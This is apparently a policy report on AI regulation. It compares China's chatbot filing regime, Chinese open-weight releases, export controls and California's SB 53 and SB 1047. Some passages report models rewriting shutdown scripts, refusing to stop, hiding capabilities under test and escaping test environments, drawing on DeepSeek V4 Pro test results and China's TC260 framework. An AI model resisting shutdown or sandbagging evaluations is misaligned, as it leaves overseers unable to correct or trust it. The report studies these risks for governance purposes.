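Developers in China can also be prosecuted over services on foreign platforms, because the filing exemption for services offered only abroad does not protect them from criminal law. A court in Yuyao, in Zhejiang province, sentenced six people to prison terms ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months over a chatbot that produced obscene text and images. They launched it on an overseas platform in January 2025, and police opened an investigation that July. 法治日报's *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026) reports that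 the service generated more than 370,000 still images but earned only about $24,000.

### Other action after launch

Local regulators can order an unfiled service offline even if nobody commits a crime. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Fangda Partners, warn clients in *Cybersecurity 2026* that the CAC may take down such services in enforcement sweeps, particularly if they have many users or generate illegal content. A small, inoffensive chatbot may go unnoticed for some time, though this is less likely on app stores, which now have to check a service's compliance before listing it. The lawyers' warning is weaker evidence than a list of named services with dates, and their example is Alien Chat, where the main charge was obscenity.

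Shanghai's CAC office also ran special enforcement actions on generative AI in late 2025. *China TMT*, a newsletter from the law firm Bird & Bird, says the actions were meant to guide companies to comply.

The clearest removals came under the labelling rules, which an app can break even if it has a valid filing number. The rules require AI-generated content to carry a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata that identifies the provider. On 25 November 2025 the CAC announced that it had acted against a batch of apps that had failed to add or check these labels. It summoned the companies, set deadlines for corrections, and removed some apps from stores or took them offline, according to Bird & Bird.

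Fines are also common in related areas of law. In October 2025 the market regulator announced a 1.2 million yuan fine for a company that had advertised a medical product with invented AI characters. An earlier issue of Bird & Bird's *China TMT* reports that another company paid 200,000 yuan for using AI to imitate a famous television host in food advertisements. Both cases concerned breaches of advertising law rather than the launch of a model.

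In summer 2026 several companies, including ByteDance, withdrew AI companion services. New rules for AI that imitates a human personality had taken effect on 15 July. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 et al., 2026) says the rules' central concern is that such services may manipulate users emotionally. ByteDance directed its users to another of its apps, built around AI characters and stories, but Fortune (2026) reports that some people tried to recreate their lost partners by uploading old chats elsewhere. Under the rules, a companion service needs a further security assessment when it reaches certain thresholds, such as one million registered users. Alien Chat, with 116,000 registered users, would have been far below that threshold.

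### The missing record of refusals

The CAC does not publish refusals, and it may issue few, since companies that fall short can keep trying. Some of these companies eventually appear on the list of accepted services, which does not show how long they waited or what they changed. Others give up and leave no public record. Even Apple's delay became public mainly through the press and Apple's own statements, and few companies attract that much attention.

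The published totals allow a rough estimate of the queue. The CAC accepted about 50 services a month in the first ten months of 2026. If these services waited two months on average, as companies in Beijing do, about 100 were waiting at any one time. If the average was four months, about 200 were. Neither figure includes companies whose filings were never accepted.

No known delay or removal was based on catastrophic risk, such as a model's ability to help someone build a biological weapon. The known reasons were a foreign model, obscene content and missing labels, and no reason has been published for Ernie Bot. Officials may have privately held back a model over a severe danger, but they would have had to go beyond the technical standard to do so.

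### The cost of waiting

A two-month wait is short compared with Apple's, but it matters because models quickly become outdated. Epoch AI estimates that downloadable models trail the best hosted ones by four months. A company with a four-month lead would lose half of it while waiting for approval. It would also have to pay its staff and rent chips while earning nothing from the Chinese public.

Companies can reduce this burden by launching abroad first or by selling only to businesses. But a company that launches abroad has to comply with foreign law and find customers there, and some products for business customers may need a filing anyway. Foreign companies face a further difficulty because, as Yin and colleagues report, the CAC tends to review products more cautiously if they depend on services or infrastructure outside China, where Chinese law does not apply and the usual content controls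 are often missing.

Lighter registration for apps built on a filed model has probably helped more than the CAC's other steps to shorten the wait. Local offices registered 35 such apps in September and October 2025 and 224 in the same months of 2026, while full filings rose more slowly, from 73 to 133. The CAC official who advised foreign phone makers to use an approved Chinese model was suggesting a similar shortcut.

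The Interim Measures do not mention weight releases, so a developer that wants people to have access to its model sooner can also publish the weights, as DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot have done.

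## Chinese open-weight releases in 2026

Because the filing rules apply only to public services, a Chinese company can publish a model's weights without the CAC's approval. A filing would reveal little about the danger of publishing them anyway, since its tests focus on political and social content. Developers have therefore had to decide for themselves whether a model's weights are too dangerous to publish. Between August and December 2026, three developers limited a release or set conditions for future ones, and there is no sign that a regulator required them to. In October, the government proposed its own control under export law.

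### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company sold hosted access but withheld the weights for two weeks because the model had become so good at finding and exploiting security flaws.

Z.ai let GLM-5.3 practise in closed environments to make it better at finding security flaws, but its ability to exploit them improved more than the company had intended. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn real vulnerabilities into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, against 24.4% for its predecessor, GLM-5.2, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Two leading American models, Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.0% and 76.5%. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, slightly ahead of both. These gains came from fine-tuning GLM-5.2, without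 a new pre-training run, so a rule based on pre-training compute would have treated the two models alike.

Z.ai planned to spend the two weeks testing the model with selected security partners and strengthening its safeguards. It also disclosed that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, and offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. The delay gives defenders a head start, but two weeks is a short time to fix flaws in software as widespread as the Linux kernel, where the models had found some of them. Z.ai also acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the weights after release. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register to use their most capable hacking models, a more lasting restriction that they can enforce because they host the models themselves.

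The weights were available for download by 22 October, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). The delay appears to have been Z.ai's own decision.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

When Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October, it said it had removed cyber-related data from the model's training material and from the environments where it practised tasks, while keeping its general coding skills. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company did not want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It planned to publish the model's weights by 4 November.

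K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, while a similar version without the risk-reduction measures scored 90.5%. K3.1 Pro failed twice as often (19.0% against 9.5%), a real reduction in capability, but it is still a capable hacking tool and scored higher than its predecessor.

This method still works after release. A user who downloads the weights can run them without the developer's filters, but has to retrain the model to give it knowledge it never had. That may not be very hard for a well-equipped attacker, given how much GLM-5.3 gained from fine-tuning alone. Having less knowledge of hacking presumably also makes a model worse at helping organisations inspect and secure their own software, which Moonshot itself argues is a benefit of open-weight models.

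There is no sign that a regulator required the change, although the timing might suggest it. Eight days earlier, two ministries had proposed export restrictions on AI that helps find vulnerabilities. But a company has to filter data before training on it, so Moonshot must have decided before the proposal was published. It could still have known about the proposal, because the Ministry of Commerce had consulted major companies in advance, according to the ministry's published answers to reporters.

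### DeepSeek's release policy

DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, published a policy for all its future releases on 3 December. The 12-page document summarises an internal framework. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) describes the framework in detail. The framework covers four risk areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. DeepSeek defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably steer, modify or shut down a model (赵, 2026, *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*). Examples include a model that copies itself, deceives people or resists changes to its goals.

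In each area, DeepSeek tests what the model can do, then whether it tends to do it, and finally whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The company decides separately whether to offer hosted access and whether to publish the weights, because its filters run on its own servers and do not come with the files. A model that qualifies for the website may therefore not qualify for download, and DeepSeek has to repeat the tests without the filters before publishing weights.

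DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, to test its V4 Pro model, and the results came out on 25 November. According to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of cases with the provider's filters and in 40% without them. The 40% figure is the relevant one for someone who has downloaded the weights.

DeepSeek then places the model in one of three tiers, L1 to L3, by comparing it with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading models that are available only as hosted services. It does this separately for each risk area, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) points out, and does not use an overall ranking. Suppose DeepSeek has trained a model named Kestrel, with these scores for dangerous ability:

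| Risk area | Kestrel | Strongest open-weight model | Leading hosted models | Kestrel's tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 60 | 55 | 78 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological risks | 40 | 48 | 70 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 52 | 57 | 66 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 30 | 36 | 50 | L1 |

The scores are a simplification, because DeepSeek relies on expert judgement and has not set numerical limits. On average, Kestrel is weaker than the strongest open-weight model (45.5 against 49). If it were weaker in every area, DeepSeek could publish the weights after its ordinary safety assessment. But Kestrel is at L2 for cyberattacks, so DeepSeek must first analyse how close the remaining risk comes to its "red lines", the levels of risk it will not accept. It must also apply its safeguards strictly, prioritising those that still work after release, and consider releasing the model in stages. Finally,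 it needs the approval of its new ethics committee.

If Kestrel scored 80 for cyberattacks, it would be at L3. DeepSeek could then publish the weights only if it had documented internally that the remaining risk was safely below the red line. The committee would also have to approve, as Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports. Otherwise DeepSeek could still offer Kestrel as a hosted service if the service passed its own assessment. When DeepSeek finds a risk unacceptable, it can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

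The tiers depend on what other companies release. If a rival published weights that score 65 for cyberattacks while DeepSeek was still deciding, Kestrel would drop to L1 and no longer need the committee's approval, although nothing about it had changed. This makes some sense, since an attacker who can already download a stronger model gains little from Kestrel. But if every developer reasons this way, a series of small increases could make the models anyone can download much more capable. DeepSeek's policy partly addresses this by requiring the company to record a model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one.

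L3 may also apply rarely. If downloadable models trail the best hosted ones by about four months, as Epoch AI estimates, most of DeepSeek's models should fall short of the frontier in most areas. A model's level will also depend largely on which tests the company uses. Under the same rules, GLM-5.3's CyberGym score would have placed it at L3 for cyberattacks, but its ExploitBench score would have placed it at L2.

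The committee has at least seven members, from management and the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, so some of the people who decide on a release will come from teams that want it to happen. The committee may invite outside experts but does not have to. DeepSeek separates the staff who evaluate a model from those who manage its release, but it has not committed to publishing its full analysis of safety margins, which will make its L3 decisions hard to check.

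No regulator appears to have required the policy. Its title uses "systemic risk", the EU's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models, so DeepSeek may have had European law in mind. In China, at least, the policy is a company's promise about its own conduct. 刘 (2026) cautions in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that it is not yet clear whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

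### Published safety results

Under the policy, DeepSeek will publish a model card with every general-purpose model. The card will list the risk areas it tested, summarise the results and explain the decision to release. This would be unusual in China. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) gives the figures:

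| | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| Published a safety result for the specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Published it at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

The nine releases in the second row are among the 31 in the first. The remaining 13 of the 857 presumably came with some safety information but no result for the specific model.

The companies may have tested many more models privately, at least for the filing. The count also goes back to 2021, before ChatGPT, and gives every release equal weight. A low share matters less if most of the 813 releases were minor versions or small models with no dangerous abilities. Even so, people outside these companies had almost no evidence about severe risks before the weights were released, when it would have been most useful.

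### The export controls proposed in October

On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI, to the country's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence (商务部, 2026). With immediate effect, and until the new catalogue is in force, companies must register on the commerce ministry's website before they export any technology on the proposed list. They must identify the recipient, the country, the technology, its purpose and the expected price.

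Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*, reports the thresholds for large models. They come from a post by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. A model is subject to the controls if it meets any one of them:

- more than 10^26 operations of training compute
- more than 2 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights
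- capability among the top ten in the world

Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot describes as a 3-trillion-parameter-class model, is over the second threshold. GLM-5.3, with 753 billion parameters, is well below it but might have qualified on capability. The capability threshold is the hardest to apply, because a model's rank depends on which tests are used and falls as competitors improve. Regardless of model size, the draft would also ban exports of models trained on "core data", a Chinese legal category for the most sensitive information, and restrict exports of those trained on "important data".

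What happens to a restricted model depends on how it leaves the country. A ministry spokesperson explained the main cases in Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026):

| How foreigners get the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Programming interface, app, website or online software | No export control |
| A light version that runs on the user's device | No export control |
| Publication as open source | Automatic licence |
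| Installation on the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Other installation on servers abroad | Export licence |

The ministries would also exclude technology that is already public, for example through open-source release or academic papers. GLM-5.3's weights were public no more than a few days after the announcement.

The draft is nearly the reverse of the filing system, which controls hosted services in China but not weights. Heron's training used about 1.6 × 10^26 operations, which is over the draft's compute threshold. If Heron's developer were Chinese, it could offer the hosted service abroad on day 221 without an export licence, but it would need an automatic licence to publish the weights on day 300.

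An automatic licence is a weak control. The spokesperson described the procedure as *ji bao ji chu*, meaning roughly that the technology can be exported as soon as the company has reported it. The ministry would learn about a release in advance but would have hardly any time to examine the model. It might have more power over models with dangerous cyber abilities, because the draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and automatic licences presumably do not apply to banned technology. It is unclear whether a general-purpose model that happens to write good malware would count as such technology. The draft would restrict, but not ban, exports of AI that helps to find vulnerabilities.

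On 22 October, six days after the announcement, Yuyuan Tantian reported that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". Neither company immediately replied to requests for comment, according to AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026). People abroad were already using DeepSeek's models, as *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) notes, so the clearance concerned the transfer of the technology itself.

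The account's wording suggests a permit, but under the announcement companies need only register. The CAC's filing also began as a form to submit and became de facto licensing without an amendment to the law, so the same could happen here. There is little evidence so far that it has, since both companies completed the process in less than a week and there is no public report of a company failing to do so.

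Comments on the draft closed on 15 November. The ministries do not appear to have issued a final catalogue by 5 December. If they have not, the thresholds and automatic licences are still proposals, and only the duty to register applies.

### China's guidance on loss of control

Chinese officials are aware of the risks that the filing tests leave out. The standards committee TC260 wrote the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* under the CAC's guidance and published it in September 2026. The framework makes preventing loss of control one of its five principles, and calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control at all times. It also warns in its preface that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement and might develop faster than people can predict or manage.

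The framework describes models that refused to stop after a user told them to shut down, and altered or disabled the shutdown script to finish a task. In its other examples, models detected that they were being tested and hid what they could do, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores.

TC260 does not treat either open or closed models as safe by default. It warns that users can disable an open model's safeguards and that the developer cannot repair every copy. It also criticises closed models because their developers set the safety rules alone and outsiders struggle to check them.

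The framework is not binding and does not give the CAC power to stop a release. Its stated purpose is to build consensus on good practice. A developer could ignore the framework's warnings about open models and still publish the weights.

### Whether Beijing could stop a release

Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the Chinese government can certainly prevent Chinese companies from publishing weights, "whether through legal or other means". Because DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were all released, Webster concludes that officials did not consider them an unacceptable risk.

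Beijing has good reasons to allow such releases. The releases put Chinese technology into products around the world, help start-ups attract investors and staff, and put pressure on American competitors' prices. Chinese companies are also short of chips, so it helps them if users run the models on their own hardware. In July President Xi Jinping called for openness in AI but also for security and control, which Webster takes to mean that the government has not yet decided how to balance them.

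Webster thinks the risk of dissidents using open models against the Communist Party is unlikely to change officials' minds. The authorities already watch the Chinese internet closely, and running the most capable models at full capacity can require millions of dollars' worth of hardware. A cyber threat to Chinese interests is a more plausible trigger, though it had evidently not been enough by August, when Webster was writing.

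Beijing could probably stop a release even without a specific law on weights, because developers need the CAC's goodwill to launch and run their services in China, and few would publish a model against the government's clear wishes. Export law now gives Beijing a more formal way to do so. In June, the US government used its export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

It is harder to infer what officials thought of the released models. They may have examined Kimi K3 and found the risk acceptable, or never tested it for dangerous abilities. They may also have asked for changes in private, as the CAC does with chatbots.

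The October draft is better evidence that Beijing is choosing to allow open weights. The ministries had consulted companies and explicitly discussed open-source releases, and they still proposed automatic licences for them. But they paired this with a ban on exporting malware-generating technology, so their tolerance may not extend to a model exceptionally good at hacking.

The test results available in July gave little reason for concern. American and British government institutes tested Kimi K3 on 41 ExploitBench tasks, and it never achieved the most severe outcome, running code of its own choosing on the target. The most capable proprietary models did so on an average of 20 tasks with their safeguards off. A month later, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which scored 54.4% on ExploitBench in the company's own tests, against 32.2% for Kimi K3. If officials decide such models are a threat, they can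 stop later releases, but anyone who has downloaded GLM-5.3 can keep using it.

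## California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was signed by Governor Gavin Newsom on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Unlike China's filing rules, it covers published weights as well as hosted services, because a developer "deploys" a model under the act by making it available to a third party for use, modification or copying. Developers of the largest models must publish some documents, send others to the state and follow their own published safety rules. The act does not require official approval before launch, and it gives no official the power to halt a model at any stage.

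### Who has to comply

GovBuddy, a legislation-tracking site, reproduces the act's full text on its page *SB 53*. The act applies to companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. A company that uses 9 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning exceeds the threshold, with a total of 1.1 × 10^26. The count excludes the computation a model uses to answer users.

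A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it begins a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations. Heron's developer would have qualified on day 1, although Heron did not pass that threshold until day 58.

The heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which had more than $500 million in gross revenue, including that of affiliates, in the previous calendar year. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a start-up that earned $300 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 would have only the lighter duties until the end of 2027. Neither definition depends on where a company is based, though California might struggle to collect a penalty from one that does no business there.

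### The duties in order

Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes falls in a company's share price and harm from information that people could easily have found elsewhere. It covers risks from developing, storing and using a model as well as from deploying it, so it applies before launch.

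If Heron's developer were a large frontier developer, its duties would fall as follows.

| Stage | Duty | Also applies to smaller frontier developers? | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| From day 1, training | Publish a safety framework and comply with it | No | The public |
| From day 1, training | Protect whistleblowers | Yes | The Attorney General, federal authorities or managers |
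| From day 101, internal use | Send summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months | No | The Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
| Day 150, the break-in | Report within 15 days of discovery, if the incident qualifies | Yes | The Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
| Day 221, launch | Publish a transparency report by the time of launch | Yes, but without the risk summaries | The public |
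| Day 300, release of weights | Nothing new, unless the company has substantially modified Heron | | |

The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. It must also explain how the company reviews its risk assessments before deploying a model or using it extensively in-house. But the act does not set a level of danger at which the company must stop. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), which analysed the bill for California's lower house, noted that it prescribes no specific standards. A company can therefore accept more risk than its competitors, as long as it describes its approach and follows it.

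A developer must publish the transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deployment. If Heron's developer sold early access to a few customers on day 200, the report would be due that day. Giving the model to outside experts mainly for testing would not trigger the duty. A smaller developer need only list the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and explain how far outside evaluators were involved. It may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but it must describe the kind of material removed and the reason, and keep the full version for five years.

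Every three months, a large developer must send a summary of "any assessment" of the risk from internal use of its models to the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that coordinates disaster response. This is the only regular information California receives about models that nobody outside the company can use. The duty has two weaknesses. The company may propose a different "reasonable schedule", and having to summarise any assessment does not by itself require the company to make one. The obligation to assess comes indirectly from the company's framework, which must explain how it assesses the risks of internal use.

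The 15 days for reporting a critical safety incident start when the developer discovers it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police. Most categories of incident require actual death, injury or catastrophic harm, so Heron's break-in might not qualify. Members of the public can report incidents too. The office must review developers' reports and may review the public's. From 2027 it must produce an annual summary for the governor and legislature, without naming the companies. If the federal government sets reporting rules that are at least as strict, the office may let developers follow those instead.

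### Protection for whistleblowers

The act protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the Attorney General (the state's chief law officer), a federal authority or a manager if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. The second ground covers a company's failure to follow its own framework. For example, if a company promises in its framework to test every model for help with biological weapons and then skips the test, an employee who reports the omission has legal protection even if no other law required the test.

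A large developer must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and give each person who makes a report monthly updates. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) argues that late amendments narrowed SB 53's whistleblower protections. One removed protection for contractors, such as outside red-teamers. An engineer on a product team may also not be covered, although California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report violations of the act. These gaps matter because the act gives the state no inspectors, so the state may learn of a breach only if someone at the company reports it.

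### Penalties for broken promises

A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a prohibited false statement or does not comply with its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, so the act sets no fine for them if they break the lighter duties they have.

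The last two grounds give the act some indirect control over launches. If Heron's developer promises in its framework to have an outside team test every model before launch, then launches Heron on day 221 without that test, the Attorney General can sue. The state can also sue if the developer publishes a materially false statement that the test took place, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Complaints against OpenAI have already raised the question of what counts as a departure from a framework.

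But if the company has written only that it "may" use outside testers, the same launch is not a violation. The company can also change its framework, and it has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and a justification. Under the act's wording, it might be able to relax a rule on day 220, launch Heron the next day and publish the change on day 250. A court could decide that the old version still applied until publication, but the act does not settle this.

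A $1 million fine is small for these companies, at 0.2% of the lowest annual revenue that makes a developer "large". Several violations would cost more, but the act has no rule for counting them. If a company skips the same promised test on three models, that might count as one violation or three. A public lawsuit over safety could hurt the company more than the fine, particularly if it sells to governments or banks.

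A penalty also does not require the developer to withdraw the model. The Attorney General could win the case against Heron's developer while Heron stayed online throughout. SB 53 does not provide for a court order restricting a model, and it mentions injunctions (court orders to do or stop doing something) only for employees who face retaliation. The act preserves the state's powers under other laws, so a court might still restrict a model on other grounds.

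### SB 1047, the stricter bill

California nearly enacted a stricter law, SB 1047, in 2024. Scott Wiener, the San Francisco state senator who later wrote SB 53, steered it through the legislature. The bill, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train.

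The bill would have required a developer, before training a model, to secure it against theft and misuse and to build a way to promptly shut down both the training run and every copy under the developer's control. The developer would also have had to write a detailed safety protocol, publish a redacted copy and show the Attorney General the full text on request.

The bill would have imposed more duties before a developer released the model or used it for anything except training and evaluation. The developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat its tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the bill would have prohibited using or releasing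 the model. For Heron, this prohibition would have applied from day 101, when staff started using it, about four months before the public launch.

Even under SB 1047, developers would have judged the risk of their own models and would not have needed a license. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved regulations and guidance, not individual models. The state could still have stopped a dangerous model if it learned of the danger and the Attorney General persuaded a court to issue an injunction. Independent auditors would have checked each developer's compliance every year from 2026.

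The penalties were also larger. If a violation harmed someone or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the state could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used for training, and up to 30% for later violations. Heron's training took 50,000 chips for 90 days, or 108 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, that would cost $216 million, so a first penalty could have reached $21.6 million.

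### The veto

Much of Silicon Valley opposed the bill, as the Los Angeles Times headline *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) indicates. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, exactly a year before signing SB 53. In his veto message (Newsom, 2024), he agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but objected to regulating models by their size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

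The objection to SB 1047's size threshold is hard to reconcile with SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and adds a revenue test that exempts even more companies from the heavier duties. If a small model can be as dangerous as a large one, SB 53 misses it too. The two bills differ mainly in how much they require of the companies they cover. A size threshold is easier to defend when it triggers a published report than when it triggers a ban on release.

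The point about high-risk settings is also limited, because theft and testing accidents can happen before anyone has put the model to use. It does make sense when one company uses a model to write product descriptions and another uses the same model to help run a power grid.

### The June 2025 expert report

Newsom asked three academic leaders for policy recommendations: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their working group published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), in June 2025. The report took no position on any bill, but its argument tended to support disclosure.

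Bommasani and colleagues argued that AI companies know far more about their models than anyone else and had not agreed on what to publish, while the science of testing models was immature. The state could not just wait for evidence from accidents, they argued, because some harms might be irreversible. They therefore also counted modelling, simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other industries as evidence, and recommended policies that would generate more of it. One of their historical cases was the tobacco industry, where companies kept quiet about their own research into the dangers of smoking.

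The report summed up its approach as "trust but verify". Companies would disclose what they knew, and protected whistleblowers, outside evaluators with legal protection for their work, and a system for reporting harm after launch would provide checks on those disclosures. The report also recommended that lawmakers keep thresholds easy to change, since early choices tend to become permanent.

On 9 July 2025 Wiener announced amendments that turned SB 53 into a transparency bill based on these recommendations, according to Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Later amendments removed much of the "verify" part. The Assembly committee's analysis lists them:

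- The legislature dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030.
- It cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.
- It raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.
- It moved risk assessments for internal use from public disclosure to confidential summaries.

Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry. The Attorney General also lost the power to update the act's definitions. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the state's Department of Technology will instead make recommendations to the legislature, which would have to pass a new law to adopt them. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. This process is slow for adjusting a compute threshold, because training methods change every few months.

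### Disclosure or approval

Supporters of disclosure start from a problem that the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) calls an evidence dilemma. If lawmakers act too early, they may entrench rules that do not work, but if they wait, they may leave society exposed. Disclosure lets them act now without deciding which test result makes a model safe enough. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) likewise presents SB 53 as a blueprint for transparency that generates evidence.

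China's experience supports part of this argument. Companies there work to pass a fixed test that leaves out cyberattacks and weapons, whereas a Californian company can add a new danger to its framework as soon as it recognises one.

Anthropic, which supported SB 53, made a different argument in its letter to the committee. It said that without a legal duty, developers of increasingly powerful models might cut back their safety work and disclosures to keep up with competitors. The act makes this harder by requiring all large developers to publish the same kinds of information. Anthropic had an interest in this, since it already published a framework and detailed model reports. The law would require little extra work from it and would bind rivals that did less.

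The obvious objection to SB 53 is that companies write their own rules. Worse, the act may encourage vague frameworks, because a careful developer that makes precise promises runs a much greater risk of being penalized for breaking them than one that promises little.

One reply is that the public can at least see when a framework is vague. Anyone can compare two frameworks and see that only one company names the test results that would stop a launch. Customers and journalists can ask why, and legislators can later require the better practice. But this depends on how much the companies disclose. A reader who sees only a redacted summary cannot tell whether the tests were any good, and SB 53, unlike SB 1047, does not give the Attorney General the right to see the full text on request.

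Business groups made nearly the opposite complaint, that SB 53 demanded too much. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations told the committee that a $1 million fine was excessive for a paperwork error, and asked for 60 days to correct mistakes. They also warned that hackers might steal the confidential summaries from the state. Their strongest point was that the revenue threshold exempts small companies with powerful models, and they cited DeepSeek as an example. Bommasani and colleagues had warned against customary company-size thresholds for the same reason.

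Disclosure is a good way to find out what the standards should be, but it does little about a model that is already dangerous. A state can have the power to stop such a model without licensing every launch. SB 1047 would have let companies launch without approval and still allowed a court to step in. A judge might have found it hard to decide what risk was "unreasonable", but courts make similar judgements about other products. The objections to early technical standards therefore do not fully explain why SB 53 includes no power to halt a model.

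*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Wiener thought Newsom should have gone with the original bill. The state had just concluded that a break-in by OpenAI's agents did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. A Newsom spokesperson told Mission Local, the San Francisco news site that published the article, that the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". New York and Illinois had passed similar laws by then, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

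Ziosi also sees SB 53 as a first step and argues that California needs stronger outside evaluation, better information about serious incidents and a response to AI that automates AI research. Some of the co-authors have ties to the organizations they write about. Cuéllar, who helped lead the 2025 expert report, now works at Anthropic, and another co-author has joined the Office of Emergency Services.

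California has started to rebuild the system of outside checks. By mid-September 2026, Newsom had signed several bills on chatbots and independent audits (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). The audit laws set up a way to certify independent AI auditors, with a full registry due by 1 January 2029, but they do not yet require an audit of any model (de Boer, *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*).

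## Complaints that OpenAI broke SB 53

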